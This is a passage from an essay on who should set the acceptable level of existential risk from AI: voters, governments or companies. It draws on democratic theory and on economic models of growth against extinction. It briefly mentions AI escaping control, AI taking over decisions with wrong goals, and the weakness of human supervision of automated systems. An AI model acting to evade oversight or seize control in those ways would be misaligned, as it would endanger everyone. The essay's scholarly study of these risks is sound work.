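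Dahl illustrated this with a choice between two strategies for avoiding nuclear war. One has a substantial chance of preventing war indefinitely, but if war comes, it kills virtually every American. The other is much less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. Dahl said there can be no expert answer to such a choice. A researcher may likewise know the odds that an AI model will go wrong without knowing whether curing diseases sooner is worth the risk.

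The guardians of nuclear weapons also made technical mistakes. The United States and then the Soviet Union fitted their missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which made arms control harder, as critics relying largely on common sense had predicted. The Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single warheads. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command lacked a reliable emergency power supply. These failures are good evidence that experts make elementary mistakes, but not that voters would have done better, since nobody held a vote on either issue.

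Estimates of the risk can also depend on values. Cremer and Kemp point out that Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of control over nature. A world in which people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Researchers who use this definition have already taken a position on what humanity is for, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people share that position. This strengthens Dahl's case, because even estimating the risk, which is the experts' half of the work, involves judgements that others could reasonably reject.

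Dahl accepted that people could delegate decisions to experts, but he thought that people who know too little to judge the terms on which they can safely delegate have given their authority away. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy Itself* quotes his warning that, when this happens, "the external forms of democracy clothe a de facto regime of guardianship". He thought this had already happened with nuclear weapons.

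*Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (Dahl, 1987) describes institutions that might help citizens understand political issues. Citizens would use interactive television to look up issues, with explanations at several levels of difficulty. Commissions of scholars would set out the alternatives, estimate the consequences of each and assess how reliable the estimates are. Professional associations, not the government, would appoint the scholars. Dahl worried that he had reintroduced rule by experts in disguise.

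Dahl's other proposal was the "minipopulus", which Spada and Peixoto trace to a book he published in 1970. About a thousand randomly chosen citizens would study a single issue for a year, with scholars advising them, and then rank the alternatives. They would make no laws, but officials who disagreed with them would have to explain why. For AI, they could rank several levels of risk. If everyone selected agreed to serve, the group's median view would usually fall within about three percentage points of the middle of the population, so that, for instance, 53% of the public might want a lower level than the group's median and 47% a higher one. The year of study would then change some minds, as intended, and the result would represent what the public might think if it knew more. The scheme still depends on the scholars who write the briefings. If they all believe that AI is a controllable tool,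 or all believe the opposite, the citizens will probably end up agreeing with them.

### Ignorance and fear

The philosopher Jason Brennan, who defends giving more political power to the knowledgeable, argues that voters' proven incompetence justifies restricting who takes part. Few voters could explain how developers train a frontier AI model, let alone how it might escape control. David Estlund replies, in an argument Rost cites, that knowing more doesn't give anyone the right to rule. He calls the opposite assumption the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor, for example, knows more than her patient about an operation but can't order him to have it.

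That reply supports the voters' right to decide but doesn't help them decide well. A voter can't choose sensibly between a 0.1% and a 2% risk without some idea of what AI might do for people and what the numbers mean. Dahl himself described an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky which suggests that the wording of a referendum could change its result. Respondents chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain rescue. When the researchers reworded the same options, most chose the gamble, and sophisticated respondents switched as readily as naive ones.

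Dahl used this result against the experts, but it applies equally to voters. A ballot could describe a 0.1% risk of extinction as a 99.9% chance of safety or as an expected eight million deaths, and the two versions might well lead to different votes. Whoever wrote the question would have considerable influence over the level of risk voters accept. Dahl's year of study would help, because a group that discusses the choice for months can hear it described both ways.

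Sean Donahue argues in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy* that rule by experts denies people the chance to achieve something morally worthwhile together. This would be a reason to let people decide even if experts would do better. The argument has some appeal for ordinary politics, but it is a weak reason to accept a greater chance of extinction, which would end all such achievements.

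Another common worry is that voters fear new technology and would set the acceptable level of risk far too low. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many people think the public is too cautious about genetically modified crops and nuclear power. They regard this caution as useful because it means the public does not have biases that make it indifferent to global catastrophe. They think ordinary citizens are unlikely to tolerate risks that could kill much of the electorate, and would restrain experts who proposed extreme remedies, such as constant surveillance of everybody to prevent a catastrophe.

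As evidence, Cremer and Kemp cite findings that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. The famine finding is weak evidence about extinction, because politicians prevent famines partly out of fear that the survivors would vote them out, and extinction would leave no survivors to vote. Cremer and Kemp's own account of nuclear weapons also weakens their argument, since an elected American government gave one person, the president, the power to launch a nuclear war.

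Too much caution also does harm, as Aaronson's example of nuclear power suggests, and some of it would fall on patients whom AI could have cured. But voters who set the limit too low can raise it later if the technology turns out to be safe, while those who set it too high may not get another chance. An electorate that fears AI too much is therefore safer for existential risk than one that fears it too little, though it may not be safer for those patients.

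### Outvoted minorities and irreversible losses

In the five-voter example, the majority exposes two people to a danger they reject. Democracies usually protect minorities through individual rights, but nobody can exempt two people from extinction. Lowering the limit to protect them would deny the other three voters benefits they consider worth the risk, so any limit overrides someone's preference.

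Unlike in the usual tyranny of the majority, people who vote to accept a 0.1% risk of extinction run that risk themselves, which gives them a reason to take it seriously. This safeguard is weaker when the benefits of AI are unequal. Elderly voters who hope that AI will extend their lives, for example, might accept a gamble that the young would refuse. The safeguard is weaker still for lesser catastrophes that the majority could expect to escape, such as an AI-assisted attack on the water supply of one poor region.

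A better argument against simple majority rule is that extinction is irreversible. Losers normally accept a vote partly because they may win the next one. Dahl similarly defended democracy by saying that the chance to make mistakes is also a chance to learn. Neither reason applies to a mistake that kills everyone, so people who want to take an irreversible step might need more support than people who want to wait.

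Suppose the law bans AI development, and raising the permitted risk takes four votes out of five. Four voters accept a risk of one in a million, but only three accept 0.1%, so the limit becomes one in a million, a thousand times stricter than the 0.1% a simple majority would set. If each voter has a veto, the most cautious voter keeps the limit at zero.

A supermajority rule makes existing law harder to change, so its effect depends on the starting point. If the law already permits a 2% risk and any change needs four votes, the limit stays at 2%, because only three voters want to lower it. Depending on the starting point, the same rule and the same voters then produce limits that differ by a factor of 20,000. Most countries have no ban on developing more powerful AI, so requiring broad agreement to change the law would mostly benefit the companies.

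A better rule would require four votes to raise the limit but only three to lower it. Starting from 2%, the voters would lower the limit to 0.1%. Starting from a ban, they would still end at one in a million. The starting point would still change the result, but by a factor of 1,000 instead of 20,000, and the rule would favor caution.

Requiring a supermajority to accept more risk departs from strict equality, because a vote against more risk counts for more than a vote for it. Supporters of AI can also argue that waiting has irreversible effects, since patients die in the meantime and a less careful country might build superintelligence first. These are serious objections to a long ban, but a delay leaves most people alive to reconsider it. The case for a supermajority is therefore strongest where the catastrophe would be total and later generations could still build the technology if the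 current vote rejected it. It is much weaker for AI products whose worst failures a government could repair.

### Voting on the level or delegating it

Voters could choose the acceptable level of risk directly in a referendum, or elect representatives who write one into law or leave it to a regulator. A referendum separates the question from the other issues that affect how people vote in a general election. Suppose 60 of 100 voters want a limit of 0.1% or lower, but 20 of them vote for a party that opposes strict limits because they like its tax policy. If the 40 voters who don't want such a low limit also support that party, it wins by 60 to 40 even though most voters disagree with it on AI. However, representatives can bargain and revise their decisions, while a number fixed by referendum may be hard to change when the evidence changes.

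One argument for delegating to a regulator is that somebody has to turn a limit of 0.1% into tests that a company can pass or fail, and no electorate can do that for each new model. Rost notes that delegating to bodies such as central banks works because legislatures can monitor them, assess their performance and take the power back. Performance is harder to assess when the risk is existential. A central bank finds out within a few years if it has misjudged inflation, but an AI regulator that allows a 5% risk each year will most likely look successful for a decade, since the chance of surviving ten such years is about 60%. Voters would have to judge the regulator by its published estimates and reasons, much as Dahl wanted citizens to understand the terms on which they delegate.

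In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from its design to its deployment. He argues that broad participation meets no genuine demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions and uses resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also considers it morally short-sighted and the wrong response to the injustices that prompt these calls. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

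These objections are stronger against public involvement in every design decision than against a single vote on an acceptable level of risk. Exposing everyone to a chance of death surely needs special authority from the public, even if choosing a chatbot's tone of voice may not. One vote also takes far fewer resources than continual consultation, and it would duplicate little of what legislatures have done, since they could already set a level but seldom have. Himmelreich's alternative is still attractive after a vote, when officials have to interpret and apply the limit.

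In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight arguments against democratising AI that they consider initially plausible but mistaken. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* points out that AI already influences the democratic processes that are supposed to control it. This is a problem for leaving the decision to existing institutions, and at least as much of a problem for referendums. If voters get their information about AI risk from AI products, the companies that make those products could influence the limit voters set for them.

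Voters can set the acceptable level of risk in a referendum and a regulator can apply it, provided that the law also specifies whose estimate of the risk counts. Otherwise the regulator could approve almost any model by relying on the most optimistic expert. The law could require that several independent groups, including pessimistic ones, each estimate a model's risk to be within the accepted level. That would make approval much harder, so voters would need to know about the requirement before they chose the level.

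## Political arguments about nations and companies as deciders

Majority rule can't settle who the voters are. *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) recounts that after a vote in Stockholm, many people argued that commuters from the surrounding suburbs should have had a say. The city could have held a referendum on whether to include them, but somebody would first have had to decide who could vote in that referendum. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A national vote on existential risk from AI raises it in an extreme form. Americans make up roughly 4% of the world's population, so a bare majority of them, about 2% of humanity, could accept a chance of extinction on behalf of everybody else.

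### A majority of whom

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought every people should decide for itself who belongs to it. In *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, Song (2012) explains that he would have called a state democratic even if it excluded citizens because of their race or sex. Robert Dahl objected that, by this standard, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote.

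Dahl favoured the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim of Roman law. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he worried about how far it extended. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that Latin Americans should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much.

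The political theorist Robert Goodin went much further in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). Suppose a town votes on whether to build a factory beside a river. People downstream get dirty water if the town approves it and are unaffected if the town refuses. Who is affected therefore depends on the result, which depends on who votes. Song reports that Goodin found the principle incoherent when it covers only the people a decision actually affects. He would include "anyone who might possibly be affected by any possible outcome of any possible question" on a ballot, which gives virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything.

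Other theorists dispute this. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the narrower reading against the charge of incoherence. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that only Goodin's reading is coherent, but objects that this reading is useless for drawing boundaries between electorates.

The dispute matters little for decisions about existential risk from AI. If a country permits dangerous AI, everyone alive bears the risk, and if it forbids it, people everywhere may go without the cures and income it could have brought. Either decision affects the whole world, so the circularity in the factory case doesn't arise. Foreigners can also claim a vote on this question without claiming one on American school budgets. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal (2025) similarly say that AI's development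 should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone.

A more basic doubt is whether being affected by a decision gives anyone a right to vote on it. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (2021) argues that the three usual justifications (protecting people's interests, self-government and welfare) all fail. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) repeats Robert Nozick's example of a rejected marriage proposal, in which the suitor may suffer a great deal from the decision but has no right to vote on it. The chapter concludes that the principle works better as a guide to how people should decide than to who should decide, since people should usually consider the interests of those they affect. On this view, an American government could set the acceptable level of AI risk alone, provided it took foreign deaths into account.

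The marriage example is a poor guide to decisions about extinction, though. The suitor has no vote because the woman is deciding about her own life. Nobody has a comparable right to decide whether strangers survive, so a foreigner who demands a say isn't interfering in anyone's private decision.

### Votes only for those a law binds

The main rival view gives a vote only to people who are subject to a law. As Song explains it, a state invades people's autonomy when it forces them to obey, so it owes them a part in making its laws, but it doesn't owe a vote to everyone those laws affect. In Goodin's example, a national fishing quota binds only domestic fishermen, although it changes how many fish are left for foreign ones.

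Under this view, an American law that limits existential risk to 0.1% binds companies in the United States but nobody in Kenya, so Kenyans get no vote on it. But the view also extends the electorate abroad in some cases. In a later chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin points out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorist attacks, wherever they do it. If subjection to a law earns a vote, those foreigners should have a vote on it. Perversely, Kenyans could then claim a vote on an American law that forbade them to build dangerous AI, but not on one that let American companies endanger them.

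*Defining the demos* (2012) proposes limiting what an electorate may do instead of enlarging it. Under its proposal, any group may govern itself for mutual benefit but may not impose harms on outsiders. Foreigners need a vote only if injuries to them are unavoidable. This rule suits river pollution, which a country can keep within its borders. Nobody can confine the risk of extinction to one country, so Americans could not accept even a tiny risk without imposing it on everyone else. Somebody would again have to decide when a risk is too small to count as a harm.

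Goodin doesn't expect a world government either. He suggests instead that international law could require states to compensate the outsiders they affect. Compensation would help after an AI-assisted cyberattack, but it couldn't help people killed in an extinction.

### The case for national governments

Song argues that the electorate should be the people of a territorial state. Political equality requires enforced rights, and states do most of the enforcing. It also requires solidarity, because people who give way on one issue need to trust that others will give way on the next. She doubts that a worldwide electorate could sustain either. This is a strong argument against a world parliament with general powers, but a weaker one against a single worldwide vote on AI, which would require much less bargaining. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, ties the question of who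 votes to where a decision applies and which issues are on the agenda. An electorate that decides only one issue could reasonably be larger than one that decides everything.

Governments also have legal powers that no other decider has. They can inspect a data centre, demand a company's test results and shut down a model that exceeds the limit. A cautious company can do none of this to a reckless competitor. In a democracy, voters can remove a government whose limit they dislike.

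National security is already a government's responsibility, and a stolen AI model could be as dangerous as a badly designed one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that companies are less secure than states and lack sufficient safeguards against misuse. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that states have a duty to regulate. Under the precautionary principle, they should act against a possible existential threat before there is scientific proof, because proof may come too late and there may be only one chance to get it right. If states do have this duty, a government that lets companies set the acceptable level of risk is neglecting it.

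Experts seem to want both governments and companies involved. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, respondents assigned primary responsibility for most risks both to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough. Respondents also estimated that five of the 24 risks would still have more than a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards. The experts' opinions about who should act are only limited evidence about who has the right to choose the acceptable level of risk.

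### Foreigners, autocracies and states without AI industries

Fung and Gray illustrate the limits of national authority with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions benefit and others get worse storms. The American government takes no notice, and foreign governments, which have no democratic way to influence him, send spies and eventually soldiers. Fung and Gray also consider a case where the United States is well governed and its people support him, but the foreigners he harms still have no vote.

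A popular American government that accepted a 1% risk of extinction would be in the same position. Its electoral mandate would come only from Americans. It could invite representatives of other countries to address Congress before the vote, which Song notes Miller has proposed for people coerced by a foreign state. But legislators could ignore those representatives without hurting their own careers.

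States without AI industries have very little influence. Malawi could pass a law limiting existential risk to one in a million, and no frontier developer would have to change anything. A large market such as the European Union can do more, because companies want to sell there. Still, banning a dangerous model there doesn't protect Europeans if the company keeps running it elsewhere.

The claim that governments answer to their electorates is also false in a good part of the world. China has some of the leading AI companies, and its rulers don't face competitive elections. The Chinese government has at least as much power over its companies as the American government has over its own, but no comparable authorisation from its people. *Who Should Decide?* offers a possible defence, arguing that democracy isn't an ultimate value and that any division of power is justified by how well it serves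 values such as equality, peace and security in the circumstances. On that view, the Chinese government could be right to restrain Chinese AI companies because nobody else can, but the same reasoning would hardly justify it in letting a company endanger the world.

### How security aims can loosen the limits

Responsibility for security also gives governments a reason to accept more danger from AI, since they may fear a rival more than they fear AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that fear of China is already weakening safety standards for military AI in the United States.

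They contrast current policy with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and became a pioneer of risk analysis. Starr separated measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. He thought that in a democracy technical experts should only measure the risk, and that letting them also make the decision is a mark of an autocratic society. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in everyday life. Starr did this work during the nuclear arms race and believed Truman had been right to bomb Japan, so he was not indifferent to military rivalry.

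Starr also described two ways of valuing harm. On the individual scale, each further day of disability is worse than the last, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. The societal scale measures the harm to society as a whole. Starr observed that democracies use a mixture of the two, while autocracies and military organisations put too much weight on the societal scale to preserve the regime. Khlaaf and Myers West think American AI policy is moving the same way. If national advantage is what counts, officials can treat the deaths that an unreliable system causes among soldiers and civilians as acceptable for the sake of staying ahead.

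Safety engineers normally judge a system against a stated limit for a particular use, such as the requirements for a type of aircraft. Khlaaf and Myers West say that the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was meant to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence, looked at general capabilities instead. It ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Without an agreed limit, whoever picks the tests has a lot of control over how much risk the military accepts, and the people with the expertise to pick them often work for the developers. The policy could also defeat its own purpose, because commercial models give adversaries new ways to attack the systems that rely on them.

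Khlaaf and Myers West consider existential risk from AI speculative, and they accuse people who warn about it of helping to weaken standards. But their argument also applies to extinction, because a government that believes defeat by China would be almost as bad as extinction will accept a higher risk of extinction to avoid defeat. China's government may reason the same way about the United States.

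The historical comparison is less convincing. Starr's limit was for power stations and didn't cover the chance of nuclear war, which elected American governments accepted for decades. The Cold War therefore shows that an arms race need not loosen civilian safety rules, but it offers little reassurance about risks that a government takes for security. Khlaaf and Myers West also don't identify a numerical limit for AI that a government has raised. They complain that officials never set one and so left developers to do it.

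### The case for companies

A frontier developer is likely to be the first to know when a model becomes dangerous. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) says that a developer may see a jump in capability, or signs of biological or cyber misuse, that its business customers can't detect in time. The developer can also act within hours, whereas a legislature may take years. The paper therefore argues that developers may deserve an emergency veto over catastrophic releases. But it compares developers with their customers, and a veto only lets a company stop something. Knowing first that a model is dangerous is a good reason to let a company switch it off, but a much weaker reason to let the company decide that the risk is worth taking.

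Some defenders of the companies argue that people should be free to invent things without asking permission. The technology writer Greg Beato makes this case in an Undark podcast by Borel and Rothschild. Early carmakers built engines and wheels before anyone thought of stoplights, and society added rules once problems appeared. Beato accepts regulation but never pre-emptive regulation, because people often don't understand the real risks until a product is in use. One of the hosts replied that people got hurt before there were traffic laws and seat belts. Learning from accidents was tolerable with cars, since no single crash could kill more than a few people, and it is reasonable for most of AI's faults, but it can't work for extinction because no one would be left to add the rules.

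Beato also sees the market as a kind of democracy. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, millions of people could decide for themselves whether and how to use it. He finds it ironic that critics called this undemocratic and proposed handing control to a few regulators and experts. An opinion article in Townhall similarly calls the free market "a different form of democracy" and predicts that a society that voted on every advance would stop advancing, because fear would outweigh everything else.

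The journalist Adam Becker replied to Beato that a popular product doesn't have a democratic mandate, and that markets are bad at dealing with harms to outsiders. People with more money also have more influence in markets, so one large corporate customer can outweigh thousands of households. Beato himself said he would be more concerned if only three companies were making models. The Townhall article also concedes a good deal, since it would still let people vote on who gets power and what its limits are, and the power to risk everyone's life surely needs limits.

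The best political argument for letting companies decide is that the state can't be trusted to. A government that controlled superintelligence would also have an army, a police force and the power to tax, and it could use all of them to make itself permanent. A permanent dictatorship is also an existential risk, because it could destroy humanity's prospects. Several competing companies could at least check one another.

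That argument is much stronger against a government that builds superintelligence than against one that limits what companies may build, because the power to refuse permission doesn't give a regulator control of the technology. Competition also has a serious drawback, because if each company can decide for itself, the least cautious one sets the level of risk for everybody.

### The case against companies

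Company executives would die in an extinction like everyone else, which gives them some reason to be careful, but they also stand to gain far more than most people if AI goes well. An executive who expects a fortune and a place in history might honestly think it worth taking a 2% risk that someone who expects slightly better software would reject. Koessler and colleagues' point that the harm falls mostly on outsiders is therefore an objection to letting companies decide, even when their leaders fully believe in the danger.

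Companies also have no mandate from the public. The Townhall article quotes a CBS interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one," Amodei replied. He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions.

In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) considers the defence that Anthropic is open and thoughtful, having published the principles that its Claude models should follow. He replies that transparency is different from democratic authorisation, and that "intellectual labor does not confer democratic authority". Erman and Furendal reach a similar conclusion in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. They argue that technology companies may improve accountability and transparency, but currently lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic.

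The public can't remove a company's leaders, and in November 2023 OpenAI's board couldn't either. The non-profit's board, which existed to put humanity's interests ahead of profit, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman but took him back within days. In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and Tasioulas think the board gave way so easily partly because it lacked legitimacy, meaning the authority to issue binding orders. Four board members had made the decision, and their only explanation was a vague statement that Altman had not been candid enough. Landemore and Tasioulas say that decision-makers owe people reasons, and that this board seemed to owe them to nobody inside or outside the company. They take no position on whether Altman deserved to be dismissed.

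Lazar and Pascal attribute the same episode to money. They argue that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, its agenda depends on that money, whatever its legal structure. If the board instead failed because nobody recognised its authority, a body that better represented the public, such as the citizens' assemblies Landemore and Tasioulas favour, might have succeeded. But if money was the cause, an assembly inside the company would probably have lost too, unless the law required the company to obey it. We can't tell from the episode which explanation is right, though legal backing would help in either case.

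Liability gives companies a reason to be careful with ordinary products, because they have to pay for the harm they cause. It works badly for catastrophes that would cost more than a company owns. Suppose we value each life at just $1 million. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people then has an expected cost of $80 trillion. Even if someone survived to sue, a company worth $1 trillion could lose no more than that, so its expected loss would be at most $10 billion, or one eight-thousandth of the expected harm. Liability is still useful against smaller catastrophes, particularly if the law makes companies insure against them.

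### Whether a democracy should permit the pursuit of AGI

Governments that regulate AI mostly ask how to make it safer. Lazar and Pascal want the public to decide first whether anyone should build AGI. They reject the reply that AGI is inevitable, citing human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back.

Lazar and Pascal worry mainly about what happens if AGI works. It would probably be good at designing and enforcing rules, so clubs, schools and government agencies would have a strong incentive to use it. As problems multiplied faster than people could deal with them, governments might let AI choose priorities as well as carry them out. Voters could lose control of their society even if no machine rebelled. Lazar and Pascal don't think human supervision would prevent this, since decades of research on automation suggest that people who rely on a machine supervise it badly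 at critical moments.

A rule that capped only the probability of extinction would not cover this permanent loss of self-government. The danger is also much harder to quantify, because society would drift into it through many small choices, most of them popular at the time.

If democratic publics did decide they wanted AGI, Lazar and Pascal would supplement private research with a well-funded public effort driven purely by the public interest. This would reduce the conflict of interest but might create the concentration of state power that defenders of companies fear. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds that other countries could see a national project as a threat to their security.

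Lazar and Pascal argue persuasively that a company's board can't give permission to impose existential risk from AI, but they say much less about which electorate could. If Americans voted yes, American companies would have permission only from Americans, though people in other countries would also bear the risk.

### Comparing the three deciders

The table compares voters in a national referendum with a national government and a frontier developer.

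| | Voters in one country | National government | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authorisation** | Directly from citizens | From citizens, where elections are free | From owners, and from customers for each product |
| **Coverage of those at risk** | Adult citizens | Citizens, and foreigners only if it chooses to consider them | Owners, staff and customers |
| **Knowledge** | Little without time to study | Intelligence on threats, and the power to demand company data | Best on its own models, poor on society's defences |
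| **Incentives** | Share the danger, with unequal benefits | Re-election or survival in power, and fear of rivals | Profit and a lead over competitors |
| **Ability to enforce** | None without a government | Strong at home, weak abroad | Over its own models only |

Companies can share their knowledge more easily than they can acquire public authority. A government can require a company to hand over test results, and voters can learn from independent experts, so both can use what the company knows without giving it the right to decide. But a company can't gain authority over strangers by collecting more data or hiring better philosophers. Only a public body can grant that authority, and it can set limits when it does.

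One option would be to require voters, the government and the company all to agree before a dangerous project went ahead, and to let any of them stop it. If the company would accept a 2% risk, the government 0.5% and the voters 0.1%, the limit would be 0.1%. The company could still halt a model that only it knew to be dangerous, and a government worried about a rival couldn't exceed the risk its voters had accepted. Requiring agreement would cause delays, which would most affect patients who need new treatments.

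Foreigners would still have no say. Giving every other government the same veto would include those whose governments represent them, but it would push the acceptable level of risk close to zero, because any one of nearly 200 states could refuse. Giving the veto only to states with large AI industries would be more workable, but it would leave out most of the countries that bear the risk without influence over it.

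## Mathematical models of how much risk to accept

Economists have tried to calculate the acceptable level of existential risk from AI. They usually imagine a benevolent planner who adds up everybody's well-being and goes ahead with AI if that raises the expected total. These models can show how much risk is acceptable under a given set of values, and why countries and companies that act alone may accept more than they should. They don't settle who has the right to decide, because the planner is hypothetical.

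### Growth against a yearly chance of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones presented one of the best-known models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs, compared with about 2% a year in recent American history, but that each year also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. A planner chooses how long to run the AI, and if humanity survives, people keep the living standards they have reached.

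Jones needs a value for a year of life to compare growth with extinction. He takes a typical American figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left, which is $250,000 a year. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six times that (*v* = 6).

Each additional year of AI brings a gain of 0.10 and a 1% chance of losing something worth *v*. At first *v* is 6, so the expected loss is 0.06. This is less than the gain, so the planner starts. As people get richer, *v* rises because extra money does less for them and they have more to lose by dying. The planner stops when *v* reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

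How long that takes depends on how quickly extra income loses value, which economists call relative risk aversion. When it equals 1, a case known as logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much.

With logarithmic utility, *v* doesn't reach 10 until people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, over which the chance of extinction adds up to 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. With a risk aversion of 3, the total risk is 2%.

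Jones says he made up the yearly risk, and the results are very sensitive to it. If it is 2%, the first year brings an expected loss of 0.12 and a gain of 0.10, so the planner never starts, at any of these levels of risk aversion. The planner starts only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%, and nobody can estimate the danger of AI precisely enough to know whether it is. A safer technology can also lead to a greater chance of extinction, because the planner runs it for longer. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, a planner with logarithmic utility would run the AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%.

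### A single gamble

The decision to release a particular system may look more like a single bet. Suppose a government can permit an AI that will kill everyone with probability *p* and otherwise raise incomes permanently. Let death count as zero, present well-being as *v* and the gain in well-being as *g*. Refusing leaves people with *v*. Permitting gives them (1 − *p*)(*v* + *g*) on average, because they enjoy the higher level only if they survive. The two are equal when

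*p* = *g* / (*v* + *g*)

and this is the highest acceptable risk.

If income rises tenfold and *v* = 6, the gain under logarithmic utility is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, and the limit is 2.3/8.3, or 28%. With a risk aversion of 2, the gain is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 and the limit is 0.9/6.9, or 13%. At that level of risk aversion, even infinite income would raise the gain only to 1 and the limit to 14%, because well-being has a ceiling whenever risk aversion is above 1.

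The 13% in the single bet is higher than the 4% in the yearly model because the planner in the yearly model can stop as soon as another year's growth no longer justifies another year's risk. In a single bet, the planner has to accept or reject all the growth and risk together.

The formula assumes that incomes would not grow without AI. Jones also has a version with a one-off risk in which incomes grow by 2% a year without AI, so people who refuse the gamble still get richer. With a risk aversion of 2, this roughly halves the highest risk the planner accepts for infinite income, from 14% to 7.1%. The table gives the highest one-off risk the planner accepts in this version.

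| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.01 (almost logarithmic)** | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Once risk aversion reaches 2, longer life increases the acceptable extinction risk far more than greater wealth does. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and raise the limit from 4.9% to 29%. Longer life matters more because extra income quickly loses its value, while extra years of life are the same kind of good as the years that extinction would take away.

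### What Jones leaves out

Jones acknowledges that the planner in his model can't spend money on safety or wait for the risk to fall. Tom Houlden added the option of pausing in an extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024). In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, a pause is best in some cases.

The planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could justify stricter limits.

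A less visible problem is that the calculation assumes everyone has the living standards of an average American. Jones points out that poorer people have more to gain from extra income, so they should be willing to accept more risk. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a risk of up to 26% for a tenfold rise in her income. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 6.5%. A single limit for the whole world would be too strict for the first person or too loose for the second.

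The formula fails at lower incomes. With the same settings, well-being falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. A large share of humanity lives on less than that, and the formula would count their deaths as an improvement. This doesn't defeat Jones's purpose, which was to study how the answer changes with the assumptions, but his percentages would not be suitable limits for the whole world.

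### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much stricter result in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which considers AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that the economy would grow explosively only if such an AI also took over the important decisions, because human decision-makers would slow growth. The planner must therefore choose between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year under human control and perhaps 30% a year under an AI that might have the wrong goals and kill everyone.

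In the main case, with a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. With a risk aversion of 2, the limit falls to about 1 in 87,000. With logarithmic utility it rises to 45%, and with a risk aversion of 0.7 the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

Most of the gap between 0.28% and Jones's figures comes from Growiec and Prettner's assumption about how far consumption exceeds the minimum people need to survive. They measure consumption as a multiple of that minimum and set well-being at the minimum to zero. Their results correspond to present consumption of about 47,000 times the minimum, as if a person could survive on a dollar a year. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, or roughly $17 million for an average American, compared with six years' consumption in Jones's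 model. Using Jones's value and leaving the other settings unchanged raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

Someone could defend placing a very high value on humanity's survival. Growiec and Prettner mention that a species may have reason to fear extinction more than its members fear their own deaths, since other people's children can replace individuals who die. But they don't use this to justify the figure of 430. Their headline limit therefore depends mainly on a choice of scale that they never defend, so it is weak evidence that ordinary attitudes to risk rule out a 1% chance of extinction.

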